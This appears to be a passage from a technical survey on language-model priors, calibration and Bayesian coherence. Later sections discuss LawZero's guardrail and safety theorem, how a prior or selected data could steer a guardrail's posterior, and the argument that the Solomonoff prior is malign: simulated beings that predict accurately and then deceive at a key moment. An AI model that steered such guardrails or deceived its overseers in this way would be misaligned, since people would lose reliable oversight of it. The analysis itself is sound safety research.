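| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps more weight. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The persistent gap was statistically clear for DeepSeek, Gemini, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was tiny. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but averaging over several attempts would reduce GLM's, which came mostly from unstable answers, and wouldn't remove Gemini's.

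The models passed simpler tests. Their probabilities for the possible causes nearly always added up to 1, and they were close to consistent when the question stated every number and needed only a calculation. They distinguished almost perfectly between observing a cause and imposing it, but on one question about imposing a cause, DeepSeek and GLM each gave the probability for observing it. The gaps were largest for chains of several claims with evidence expressed in words such as "usually", where Haiku averaged 0.80 and Gemini 0.64.

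Longer reasoning did not make a model more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Large gaps did predict worse answers. Depending on the model, answers with gaps above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with gaps below 0.1. A system like Scientist AI could use the gap to flag answers that are likely to be bad, because computing it doesn't require knowing the truth. But even GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were about four times as large as its inconsistencies, so coherence alone is not enough to make a model accurate.

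*From Prompts to Posteriors* uses questions about future events to test other rules, including that a model should give the same event the same probability under different descriptions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) deals with changes over time, where today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. In the lawn example, the probability of rain is 1/3. Checking the street will raise it to 0.90 if the street is wet (probability 0.35) or lower it to 0.03 if it is dry (probability 0.65), and the weighted average is still 1/3. Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that modern language models break this rule in simple synthetic experiments.

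### Before and after the evidence

Some researchers use the change in a model's answers as a guide to what to investigate. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes code to test them, and favours lines of research where the results surprise the model. It asks the model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true, without the test result, and $n$ times with it. If $k$ of the first answers and $k'$ of the second are "true", its estimates are

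$$\text{before: }\frac{1+k}{2+n}\qquad\text{after: }\frac{1+k+k'}{2+2n}$$

A change counts as a surprise if the estimate reaches or crosses 50%. With ten answers each time, a complete reversal from ten "true" to none moves the estimate from 92% to only 50%, even if the experiment was decisive. The formula averages old and new answers without using the probability of the result under the hypothesis, so the second estimate isn't a Bayesian posterior. The sampling temperature of 0.7 also sharpens the answers, so a model that gives "true" a probability of 80% when it answers directly would produce it 88% of the time.

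This measure works for finding surprises. People with science degrees were also surprised by 67% of the findings it flagged, compared with 11% of those flagged when the search simply asked the model whether a result was surprising. However, these percentages measure only agreement with people.

The system asked the model for each prior without showing it findings from earlier in the run. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) first showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53, so more than a third of the original surprises could have been expected from earlier findings. Experts judged that earlier findings were relevant to 30% of the surprises they reviewed in neuroscience and 25% in social science. Priors based on every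 earlier finding predicted the model's eventual answers slightly less well than priors based on the 25 closest, whereas an ideal Bayesian would not do worse on average with more evidence.

Bayes' rule also determines how large each change should be. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a line of cancer cells. They then revealed up to 16 related experimental results and asked for a new probability after each one. When a model raises the odds by one bit, the odds that the hypothesis is true should on average double. Every model changed its probabilities too much. The open model Qwen3, answering without reasoning, made changes about eight times too large, so a 3-bit change should have been about 0.4 bits. On average, this is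 like raising the likelihood to the eighth power, which gives the prior far too little influence. Frontier models overreacted less.

### Probabilities for real experiments

On the same biological hypotheses, Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%. But both models were poorly calibrated, because their probabilities were systematically too low. Their *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false), were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

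The benchmark's design may partly explain this. Igoe and colleagues made exactly half of the hypotheses true, although the source data are unbalanced, so a model that has learned how rarely drugs affect a given gene would give probabilities that look too low. Telling the models to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated but worse at ranking hypotheses.

A model can be much too optimistic about other things, such as its own chance of solving a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its ranking was again respectable, since a problem it settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time. The model was predicting its own success, which is different from estimating the probability that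 a conjecture is true.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism about ranking. It tests predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but their accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever the rating. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, also reports that background information often improved the models' answers without changing their confidence. The tested models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the latest,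 and a five-point rating is cruder than a probability, so the biology results are probably a better guide to current models.

### String probability or stated probability

| | String probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | How likely this wording is after this prompt | How likely the theory is to be true |
| Cost per theory | One pass through the model, with access to its token probabilities | A written answer, often after long reasoning |
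| Sum over rival theories | At most 1 over all strings | No limit, if each theory gets its own question |
| Largest prior advantage | Hundreds of bits | 6.6 bits, in whole percentages from 1 to 99 |
| Common errors | Penalises long wordings, rare words and unfamiliar ideas | Depends on the wording, the order of evidence and the options offered |

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which the probabilities models stated were sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. But stated probabilities make an awkward prior for a large space of theories. In Igoe and colleagues' experiment, models that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than a hundred different values in 13,056 answers. Suppose a model gives a sound theory 90% and each of a million arbitrary variations on it 1%. After the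 weights are scaled to add up to 1, the sound theory has only 0.009%. A prior based on string probability avoids this problem because the variations' combined probability is limited by a fixed total.

The probabilities a model states also depend on the task and the answer options. Yang and Shi had Claude Sonnet draft claims about how design choices affect neural networks, then keep those it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to doubt. When they separately asked Sonnet for its probabilities, it gave 55% or more to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. When they asked a panel of models only for the probability that an effect was higher, Claude models seemed to benefit from seeing experimental results. The benefit disappeared when the panel could also answer "lower" or "no consistent difference".

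The 1,590 answers in *Latent Coherence* cost about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for Grok 4.7. At those rates, scoring a million theories while training a sampler would cost about $2,500 with GPT-6.1 Sol or $44,000 with Grok 4.7.

### What recalibration can repair

If a model's probabilities are wrong in a regular way, one can fit a correction to questions with known answers. A common method, *Platt scaling*, changes a probability $p$ into $p'$ by

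$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match the outcomes. The conjecture study is a good place to try it. The average estimate of 62% corresponds to odds 14 times as high as the actual success rate, so a crude correction is to divide all the odds by 14 (that is, $a=1$ and $b=-2.6$):

| Average stated probability | Number of problems | After dividing the odds by 14 | Actually settled |
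|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 42 | 7% | 5% |
| 62% | 19 | 10% | 5% |
| 72% | 17 | 16% | 18% |
| 83% | 8 | 25% | 38% |

Correcting the estimates with a single number removes most of the error, but this overstates the improvement because the correction was fitted to the same 87 problems. The table omits one problem with an estimate of 90%, which the model did not settle. On the biological hypotheses, Platt scaling brought models close to the calibration of one that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the purpose.

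A correction like this needs known answers. Yang and Shi could recalibrate their panel against every claim in their test because other researchers had already measured every combination. On one benchmark, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims were true. Nobody has such a complete set of answers for the claims that scientists most want to assess, and a correction learned from one set of questions may not suit another. For example, the models' errors about biological hypotheses and about their own success at proofs were in opposite directions.

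Platt scaling also preserves the ranking of theories as long as $a$ is positive, so a false theory that was more probable than a true one remains so. A fixed correction can't remove the persistent contradictions reported in *Latent Coherence*, because most of them differ from question to question.

Retraining the model can improve the ranking as well. Igoe and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 to minimise its Brier score on biological hypotheses and another with a similar penalty. The second version ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. When they left one field of biology out of training, good calibration carried over to that field but good ranking didn't. The calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true.

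In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate over 10,000 scenarios, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, and to write a probabilistic program for each. They ran each program to compute a posterior, then trained smaller models to reproduce it. The smaller models also became better calibrated on other benchmarks, by more than rescaling their outputs could explain. But the priors in the programs were a language model's guesses, so the training teaches a model to reason consistently from such priors but doesn't check those priors against the world.

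Recalibration helps least when the true theory has almost no weight. Dividing all the odds by 14 hardly changes the ratio between two small probabilities, so the theory stays about as far behind its rivals. Flattening the prior helps a little more. If the true theory has a prior of $2^{-200}$ and its rival $2^{-10}$, taking the square root of both cuts the gap from 190 bits to 95. But every other theory at $2^{-200}$ gains just as much, and there could be nearly $2^{200}$ of them. The problem would also be hard to detect, because checking whether one in a million of the theories given that probability are true takes several million settled cases.

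A theory with a very low prior needs evidence to overcome it. Under Chan and Cotterell's bound, a true program with a prior of $2^{-200}$ is identified after at most 200 questions that each guarantee one bit, provided that the language model proposes the program at some point and the questions can be answered.

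## Whether a language-model prior imports human biases

A language model learns its prior from text that people wrote, so its errors may resemble human errors. The prior could reflect people's habits of generalising, widely repeated false beliefs, and writers' motives.

A habit of generalising would shift the weight of a whole class of theories. If people tend to assume that any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect, a prior with the same habit gives too little weight to every theory in which two causes must act together, whether it concerns a machine, a gene or a recession. A false belief, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, raises the weight of one theory and its close relatives. A motive makes a theory's weight depend on who gains from it. If most of the text about a product comes from the company that sells it, "the product is safe" may have a high string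 probability even if no reader believes it.

Habits, false beliefs and motives each need a different kind of test question. Invented problems reveal habits, because the model can't have memorised the answers. Questions on topics that most people get wrong reveal false beliefs. To test for motives, testers would have to compare theories that are equally well supported but benefit different people. Most of the direct evidence so far is about habits.

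### One cause or two

Psychologists study these habits with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Depending on the rule the machine follows, either any one blicket is enough or all the blickets have to be on it at once. Earlier experiments found that adults tend to assume one blicket is enough even when the evidence points to the other rule, while four-year-olds follow the evidence.

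Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and six language models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which were blickets. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the right objects and the right rule:

| | Both blickets needed | Any blicket enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
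| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

All scores were higher when one blicket was enough to activate the machine than when more than one was needed. GPT-5's difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but DeepSeek Reasoner fell from a perfect score to one in three.

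The gap doesn't prove that the prior is skewed, because the order of tests also matters. With four objects and two rules, there are 32 hypotheses (a machine with no blickets never lights up). If the first test puts a single object on the machine and it lights up, 9 hypotheses remain, a gain of 1.8 bits. If it stays dark, 23 remain, a gain of 0.5 bits. When both blickets are needed, single objects always leave the machine dark, so anyone who tries them one at a time learns slowly. But in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a program that always chose the most informative next step needed about as many steps under either rule. Trying objects one at a time is itself a habit suited to a world where one cause is enough to produce an effect.

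Samiei and colleagues also had 102 adults watch somebody else's tests. When both blickets were needed, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. The watchers had the same evidence as the people they watched, and there's no obvious reason why their priors would differ, so the gap probably comes from how they used the evidence. A low score on this task can therefore come from bad inference as well as a bad prior.

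Some newer agents don't make this error. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent got both of these rules right in every run. So training on human text doesn't always lead to the error, at least when the model can run decisive tests.

Ambiguous evidence isolates the prior better. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the learner first sees evidence for one of two rules, either that any blicket lights the machine or that two are needed together, and then sees new objects on the same machine. Suppose object D alone leaves the machine dark, but D and F together light it. D can be a blicket only if two are needed. Most of the language models leaned towards the answer that fits the "any blicket" rule, that D isn't a blicket, even after seeing evidence for the other rule. Adults did the same, but four-year-olds didn't.

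Suppose a learner thinks the machine misfires one time in twenty, then sees A fail alone, B fail alone, and A and B succeed together. If one blicket is enough, at least one of these results must be a misfire, which makes the results at least 19 times (4.2 bits) less probable than if both are needed. A learner who still prefers a one-blicket theory must have favored it by more than 4.2 bits beforehand, or think the machine misfires more often.

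A skewed prior can't explain all of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models records of the ideal program's tests, which rule out every hypothesis but one. With these records, an exact Bayesian would always be right as long as its prior gave the true hypothesis any weight. Yet every model except DeepSeek Reasoner still fell well short of a perfect score when all the blickets were needed to turn on the machine.

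Their remedy treats the preference as a skewed prior and flattens it. The model generates hypotheses, a program removes duplicates and gives the rest equal weight, and the model then picks tests that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. With enough distinct hypotheses, the gap between the two rules disappeared. If a model suggests "any one is enough" nine times out of ten, removing duplicates turns odds of 9 to 1 into even odds, provided that the other theory comes up at least once. That theory will be missing from ten suggestions 35% of the time, and from fifty suggestions 0.5% of the time.

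GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models picked up the preference from text written by adults, although their experiments don't trace it to the training data. Children seem to lack it. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children performed 12.45 actions on average when all the blickets were needed and 12.39 when one was enough, whereas the 2025 models explored less when one was enough.

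### Models that follow the rules more strictly than people do

On other causal questions, most models don't share human biases. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 tasks that 48 students had done in an earlier study. Each task had two independent causes of one effect, such as rain and a sprinkler that can each wet the grass. If the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler ran should make rain seem less likely, which is called *explaining away*. People lower their estimate of rain too little. They also let news about the sprinkler change that estimate when they know nothing about the grass, although rain and the sprinkler are independent. Most of the models made neither mistake.

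Part of the first human "mistake" may come from a sensible prior about unmentioned causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance that the sprinkler is on, either one wets the grass 90% of the time, and nothing else wets it. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 100% when the sprinkler was off and 52% when it was on, a difference of 48 points. If something unmentioned also wets the grass on 30% of nights, and rain and the sprinkler each wet it only 60% of the time, the probabilities become 71% and 55%, a difference of 15 points. The students' average difference was about 10 points.

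Dettki and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the answers of both people and language models. They found that people allowed much more for unmentioned causes than most of the language models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. That may be the right way to read a puzzle, but it would be a bad prior for a system that has to discover theories, because it would give almost no weight to a cause the question didn't mention, such as the neighbour's hose.

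### Whether models prefer simple theories at all

Models might also have learned people's preference for simple explanations, and designers may be counting on this. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests for this preference with over 2,000 logic questions about invented creatures. Each question describes a hierarchy of categories with some facts removed, then lists observations that the model has to explain by supplying the missing facts.

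In Sun and Saparov's illustration with real animals, three hypotheses explain every observation: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model might keep the first two, replace the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and add that all cats are hairy. These five hypotheses also explain everything. Sun and Saparov compare the two answers by counting how often each hypothesis helps to explain an observation. Each of the three hypotheses does so 3 times, while the five average 2 times each (10 in total), so the longer answer gets a quality score of 2/3, or 0.67. If each hypothesis took 10 bits to write, a description-length prior would favour the shorter answer by 20 bits, or about a million to one.

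The seven models, which included GPT-5.4, generally scored above 80% when the tree had one level and one missing fact. Accuracy dropped a lot with taller trees and several missing facts. When the models failed, they typically gave an answer that explained every observation but wasn't the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning on checkable problems helped only moderately.

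So designers shouldn't assume that a language model has a strong preference for simplicity. But the test can't distinguish a bad prior from a bad search, because the model may never have generated the shorter answer. Showing it both answers and comparing the weights it gives them would separate the two. The rule was too narrow in the rats and squirrels example, as it was in the number game, where o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen.

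### Reading a prior from a chain of guesses

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, measured a model's prior more directly. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that answer, asked again using the new age, and repeated the process. If the model draws each answer from its posterior, the distribution of answers eventually matches its prior, whatever the starting age.

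In the lawn example, someone who believes it rained simulates the grass, which comes out wet with probability 0.9. The next person sees only whether the grass is wet or dry and draws a theory from the posterior, picking rain with probability 31%. That probability falls to 25.4% after one more round and settles at 25%, the prior probability of rain.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. GPT-4's priors about how strongly proteins affect genes looked much like those of people in an earlier study. Its most common answers for lifespans, film takings, the length of poems and three other everyday quantities also matched people's. Its prior for the share of heads in a series of coin flips had most of its weight near 0 or 1. Nearly all real coins are close to fair, so this prior seems to reflect a general tendency with proportions rather than knowledge of coins.

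People overestimate one of the quantities, the length of Pharaohs' reigns, because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic, presumably because the people who write about Pharaohs have looked up the dates. A prior learned from text reflects the people who write about a subject, who often know more than the average person.

A prior copied from text may also depend on when people wrote the text. GPT-4's median year for the arrival of superhuman AI was 2042. Zhu and Griffiths note that the experts' median moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey, so the date of the text could shift such a prior by more than a decade.

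The method has limitations. Zhu and Griffiths compared the human and GPT-4 priors by eye, since the human data were available only as graphs. The method also assumes that the model updates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which models often fail to do. The recovered priors predicted GPT-4's other causal judgements only slightly better than a uniform prior did, with correlations of 0.86 versus 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 versus 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

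### What human habits are worth

Designers might still want some of these habits. Samiei and colleagues describe the adult preference as an efficient default that works well when evidence is sparse. If one cause is enough in 90% of the cases a person meets, a learner who gives that rule a prior of 90% has an average log loss of 0.47 bits before any test, compared with 1 bit for a learner with equal priors. In a laboratory that uses both rules equally often, the loss with the 90% prior rises to 1.74 bits. A prior that seems biased in an experiment may therefore be a good one for everyday life. Ellis's experiments with a prior fitted to human judgements also show that a learner with such habits can come close to human accuracy on problems with correct answers.

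Prior knowledge saves more tests as the number of possible causes grows. Twenty objects and two rules make about two million hypotheses, and a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so a learner who gives every hypothesis equal prior probability needs at least 21 tests. A learner who already knows that only four of the objects could matter has 32 hypotheses left and may need only five tests.

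If that knowledge is wrong and the cause is among the other sixteen objects, a prior that gives them zero probability can never recover. Reserving 1% of the prior for them loses only 0.014 bits when people are right. The best case for human bias seems to be a prior that uses people's experience to set the odds but gives no possibility zero probability.

### Counting the same text twice

A system can also learn what people know by treating their writing as data, but problems arise when the same writing also shapes the prior.

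Twenty articles discuss whether a certain herb relieves headaches. Fourteen say it does and six say it doesn't. Assume that an article claims the herb works with probability 60% if it really does and 40% if it doesn't, independently of the other articles. Each article in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each one against divides them by 1.5. The net effect is $1.5^8$, or 25.6 to 1. What the system ends up believing depends on what its prior had already absorbed:

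| Prior | Odds before the articles enter as data | Odds afterwards | Probability that the herb works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the articles | 1 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
| Copies the share of articles on each side | 2.3 to 1 | 60 to 1 | 98.4% |
| Has already weighed the articles correctly | 25.6 to 1 | 657 to 1 | 99.8% |

The first row is correct. The second is roughly what string probability would give, since it follows how often people write each claim. In the third row, a model that had learned exactly the right lesson from the articles gives the worst answer, because the system then applies that lesson a second time. If careful experiments later go against the herb, each providing one bit of evidence, the correct posterior falls below 50% after five experiments, while the double-counted posterior takes ten.

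The example also assumed that the articles were independent, and popular claims often aren't. If ten of the fourteen favourable articles copy one press release, they should count as one. That leaves five favourable articles against six unfavourable, and the probability falls to 40%. Engineers could make that correction in the likelihood, but they can't remove the nine extra copies from a pretrained model's weights. If the prior comes from a language model whose training counted all twenty articles as independent, the prior odds are still 25.6 to 1, and the system's answer is 94% even with the corrected likelihood.

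### Recording who claimed what

LawZero's design keeps human text as data but separates claims from facts. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter as facts, and nearly everything else enters as a claim with its source and date. One example from Bengio and colleagues is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The data records only that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025. Whether it is true is a hidden variable, and the Predictor should give the claim a negligible probability because it clashes with the rest of the data.

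During training, whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor must then assign a probability to X itself, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it fits with everything else. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to provide most of the explanation, because one fact can account for matching claims by many unconnected people.

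Keeping track of sources also helps account for their motives. Suppose the press release came from the company that sells the herb, which would praise it with probability 95% if it works and 90% if it doesn't. Its claim then provides 0.08 bits of evidence, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary article, and the probability that the herb works drops from 40% to 32%. LawZero hopes that the separation will also stop the Predictor from imitating the goals in human writing. It cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text that mentions bad behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way, though this finding concerns models' behaviour rather than the weight they give to theories.

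Starting the Predictor from a language model already trained on the same text in raw form would undermine this sorting, so Bengio and colleagues require it to train only on the sorted records. In practice, some of the language model's prior may survive further training, as with learned samplers. In theory, the starting point makes no difference, because their training objective has a single minimum, the posterior for the chosen prior.

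Their safety argument gives a further reason. Its main theorem has the form

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C\times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss under the distribution of starting points, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to contain a coordinated harmful plan. That argument is much weaker for a network that has learned to imitate people, who do make plans and deceive each other. If $R$ were one in a hundred, the same formula would give a limit of 10, which is useless for a probability.

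Building a guardrail as smart as the agent it monitors will take far more computation from random weights than from an existing model. When LawZero opened in 2025, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that Bengio thought a guardrail should be at least that smart and planned to use open-source models to train LawZero's system. The experiments with pretrained models that the 2026 paper still allows could show what the extra computation achieves. Researchers could train two Predictors on identical records, one starting from random weights and the other from a language model, then compare the odds they give to rival theories. A persistent difference of several bits would suggest that part of the language model's prior had survived.

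### What could bring the bias back

The 2026 paper gives only requirements for sorting the text, so someone still has to build a program that reads an enormous amount of writing and sorts the records into measurements and claims. The obvious tool is a language model, but it would also learn what counts as established from human writing.

Wrongly accepting a statement as a fact would be very hard to undo. The system conditions on its facts, so the statement gets a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The paper's example of a fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's include that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but people inferred them from many measurements. A sorter in 1500 with the same standards might well have accepted as a fact that the Sun orbits the Earth. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend data-quality checks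 and more abstention. A stricter sorter that accepted only the raw measurements would be safer, but it would leave the Predictor with more to infer.

In some fields, such as much of history, nearly all the data are people's claims. Ten chroniclers may agree that a king murdered his brother because it happened, or because they all worked for the king's successor. If both explanations fit the surviving texts equally well, the prior on the chroniclers' honesty determines which is more probable. Data can help when the same chroniclers also made claims that archaeologists can check. Otherwise, a system whose prior favors trusting writers will accept the murder as fact even if the chroniclers invented it to serve the successor.

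The plan also depends on the Predictor learning to distinguish "X is true" from "people say X". Bengio and colleagues list this among the premises that still need testing. They suggest asking the Predictor about the same claim in both forms and checking that its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. Widely repeated falsehoods would make good test cases, because the answers to the two forms should differ widely.

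Even perfect sorting wouldn't make the prior neutral. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as learning from human text without absorbing people's goals and biases "as if they were established facts". Biases can also enter through the language used to measure a theory's length. Published theories would have an advantage if they could be cited in few words, and ordinary wording can also favour one theory over another. The theories in the 2026 design can use natural language, mathematics or code, and the suggested prior favours short ones. "Blickets start the machine" takes four words in English, and a reader will assume that one blicket is enough. "Blickets start the machine only when together" takes seven. At 3 bits a word, the prior favours the first theory by 9 bits, or about 500 to 1, so a plain description-length prior could reproduce the adult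 preference without a language model. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a taste for simplicity as a possible source of the preference in people. If the machine misfires one time in twenty, three clear results against the first theory are enough to outweigh the 9 bits. Writing the theories as code would avoid the problem in this case, since the Python programs for the two rules can be identical except that one uses `any` and the other `all`.

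## Choosing a prior when the posterior is used to prevent harm

A guardrail estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A change of prior can therefore determine whether the action goes ahead, even if the same change would barely affect a forecaster's average score.

Suppose a water company wants to clean its pipes with a new chemical. It has tested the chemical many times, always in cold water, with no ill effects. According to the *plain theory*, the chemical is harmless, and if the company uses it through the summer, there is a 0.1% chance of harm from unrelated causes. According to the *heat theory*, the chemical is harmless in cold water but toxic in warm water, so using it through the summer has a 90% chance of causing harm. The cold-water results are equally probable under both theories, so the ratio of their posteriors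 equals the ratio of their priors. The guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm.

If the heat theory takes 8 extra bits to describe, a description-length prior gives it a probability of 1/257, or 0.39%. The estimated risk is 0.0039 × 90% + 0.9961 × 0.1% = 0.45%, and the guardrail lets the chemical through. A language model trained on many reports of chemicals that break down in heat might give the heat theory 10%, which raises the estimated risk to 9.1%, and the guardrail blocks the chemical. The decision changes at about 6.6 extra bits. In the number game, two ordinary ways of encoding "except 32" differed by 4 bits, so a designer could easily cross this threshold without noticing.

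LawZero's 2026 design instead compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, so that existing dangers don't count against the answer. If the risk without the chemical is also 0.1%, releasing an answer that leads the company to use the chemical raises the odds about 4.5 times under the first prior and 100 times under the second. A tenfold limit would again allow the answer under the first prior and block it under the second.

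### What LawZero requires of the prior

In the 2026 safety argument, a theory is a *causal model*, a program that specifies what causes each statement about the world to be true or false, with some random noise. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give every such model a probability above zero. They also require at least one model to be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it yields the true probabilities. They defend the second requirement by arguing that the models can be programs of any length, and such programs can express every known scientific model.

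Together these conditions guarantee that some correct theory starts with a probability above zero, but they don't determine how high it is. A prior can penalise the heat theory by 8 bits or by 800 and still satisfy them. A further condition requires the data to reveal, in the long run, everything about the causal model that observation could reveal, but the water company has to decide before the summer.

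The remaining requirement is *neutrality*, which means that only evidence, not the results of acting on a theory's predictions, may change the theory's weight. A manufacturer who lowers the prior of the heat theory to protect sales violates neutrality. So does a safety engineer who raises it from 0.39% to 10% because a false alarm would do less damage than a poisoning. In LawZero's design, such caution belongs in the guardrail, where people can inspect the threshold and argue about it. Keeping caution out of the prior seems sensible, because an inflated prior would distort every answer that depends on the heat theory, including answers about which experiments to run.

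Bengio and colleagues formalize neutrality using relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A neutral predictor should give the same answers after the relabelling. They prove that the exact posterior always meets this requirement.

The proof works for any prior, which limits what the test can detect. Suppose two suppliers are equally likely to win a contract. Swapping their names leaves the prior unchanged, so the predictor must treat them alike. If somebody builds the prior to favour one supplier, the swap changes the prior, and the test no longer applies to that pair. A biased prior therefore passes because it has fewer symmetries to check. According to the paper, the test provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

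### What the guarantee leaves out

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it uses the posterior to measure danger. If the posterior puts the risk from the chemical at 0.45%, a Predictor that faithfully reports 0.45% isn't counted as dangerous for giving that answer, even if the chemical then poisons the city. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorems also don't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

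The guarantee doesn't cover an engineered prior or a dataset selected to steer the posterior. In the water example, the manufacturer could steer the posterior without falsifying any test, either by running only cold-water tests or by persuading the designers to adopt a description language with a short word for "harmless at every temperature".

Preventing harm requires a further assumption even when the posterior is good, because small risks can accumulate over many answers. If a thousand answers each raise the odds of the same disaster by 1%, together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, though each answer might pass the guardrail. The paper assumes that the posterior's guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable over the whole deployment, and says that designers of a real system would have to establish this separately.

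### Programs that try to influence the predictor

A program-length prior may have a problem even if no human manipulates it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops an argument credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some short programs in Solomonoff's prior simulate whole universes, and some of those universes could contain intelligent beings. If the beings worked out that someone was using part of their universe's output as a prediction, they might make it accurate for a long time, then change it at an important moment to get something they wanted.

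Xu argues that such a program doesn't need the extra length of an instruction to start lying, because the beings would come up with the plan themselves. The program has to specify only the laws of their universe, its starting state and which part to read as output. For a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, Xu roughly estimates the program's length at 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

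An honest program also has to find the right data. A short program may be enough to simulate our universe, but picking out one sensor on one planet could take many more bits. Xu argues that the simulated beings could save some of those bits by concentrating on places where their predictions would matter. They might consider only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they could try to predict, saving 20 to 30 bits, and only one in a thousand decisions, saving another 10. These are guesses, but a lead of 30 bits means odds of a billion to one. As long as the beings predict everything correctly, the data can't reduce that lead.

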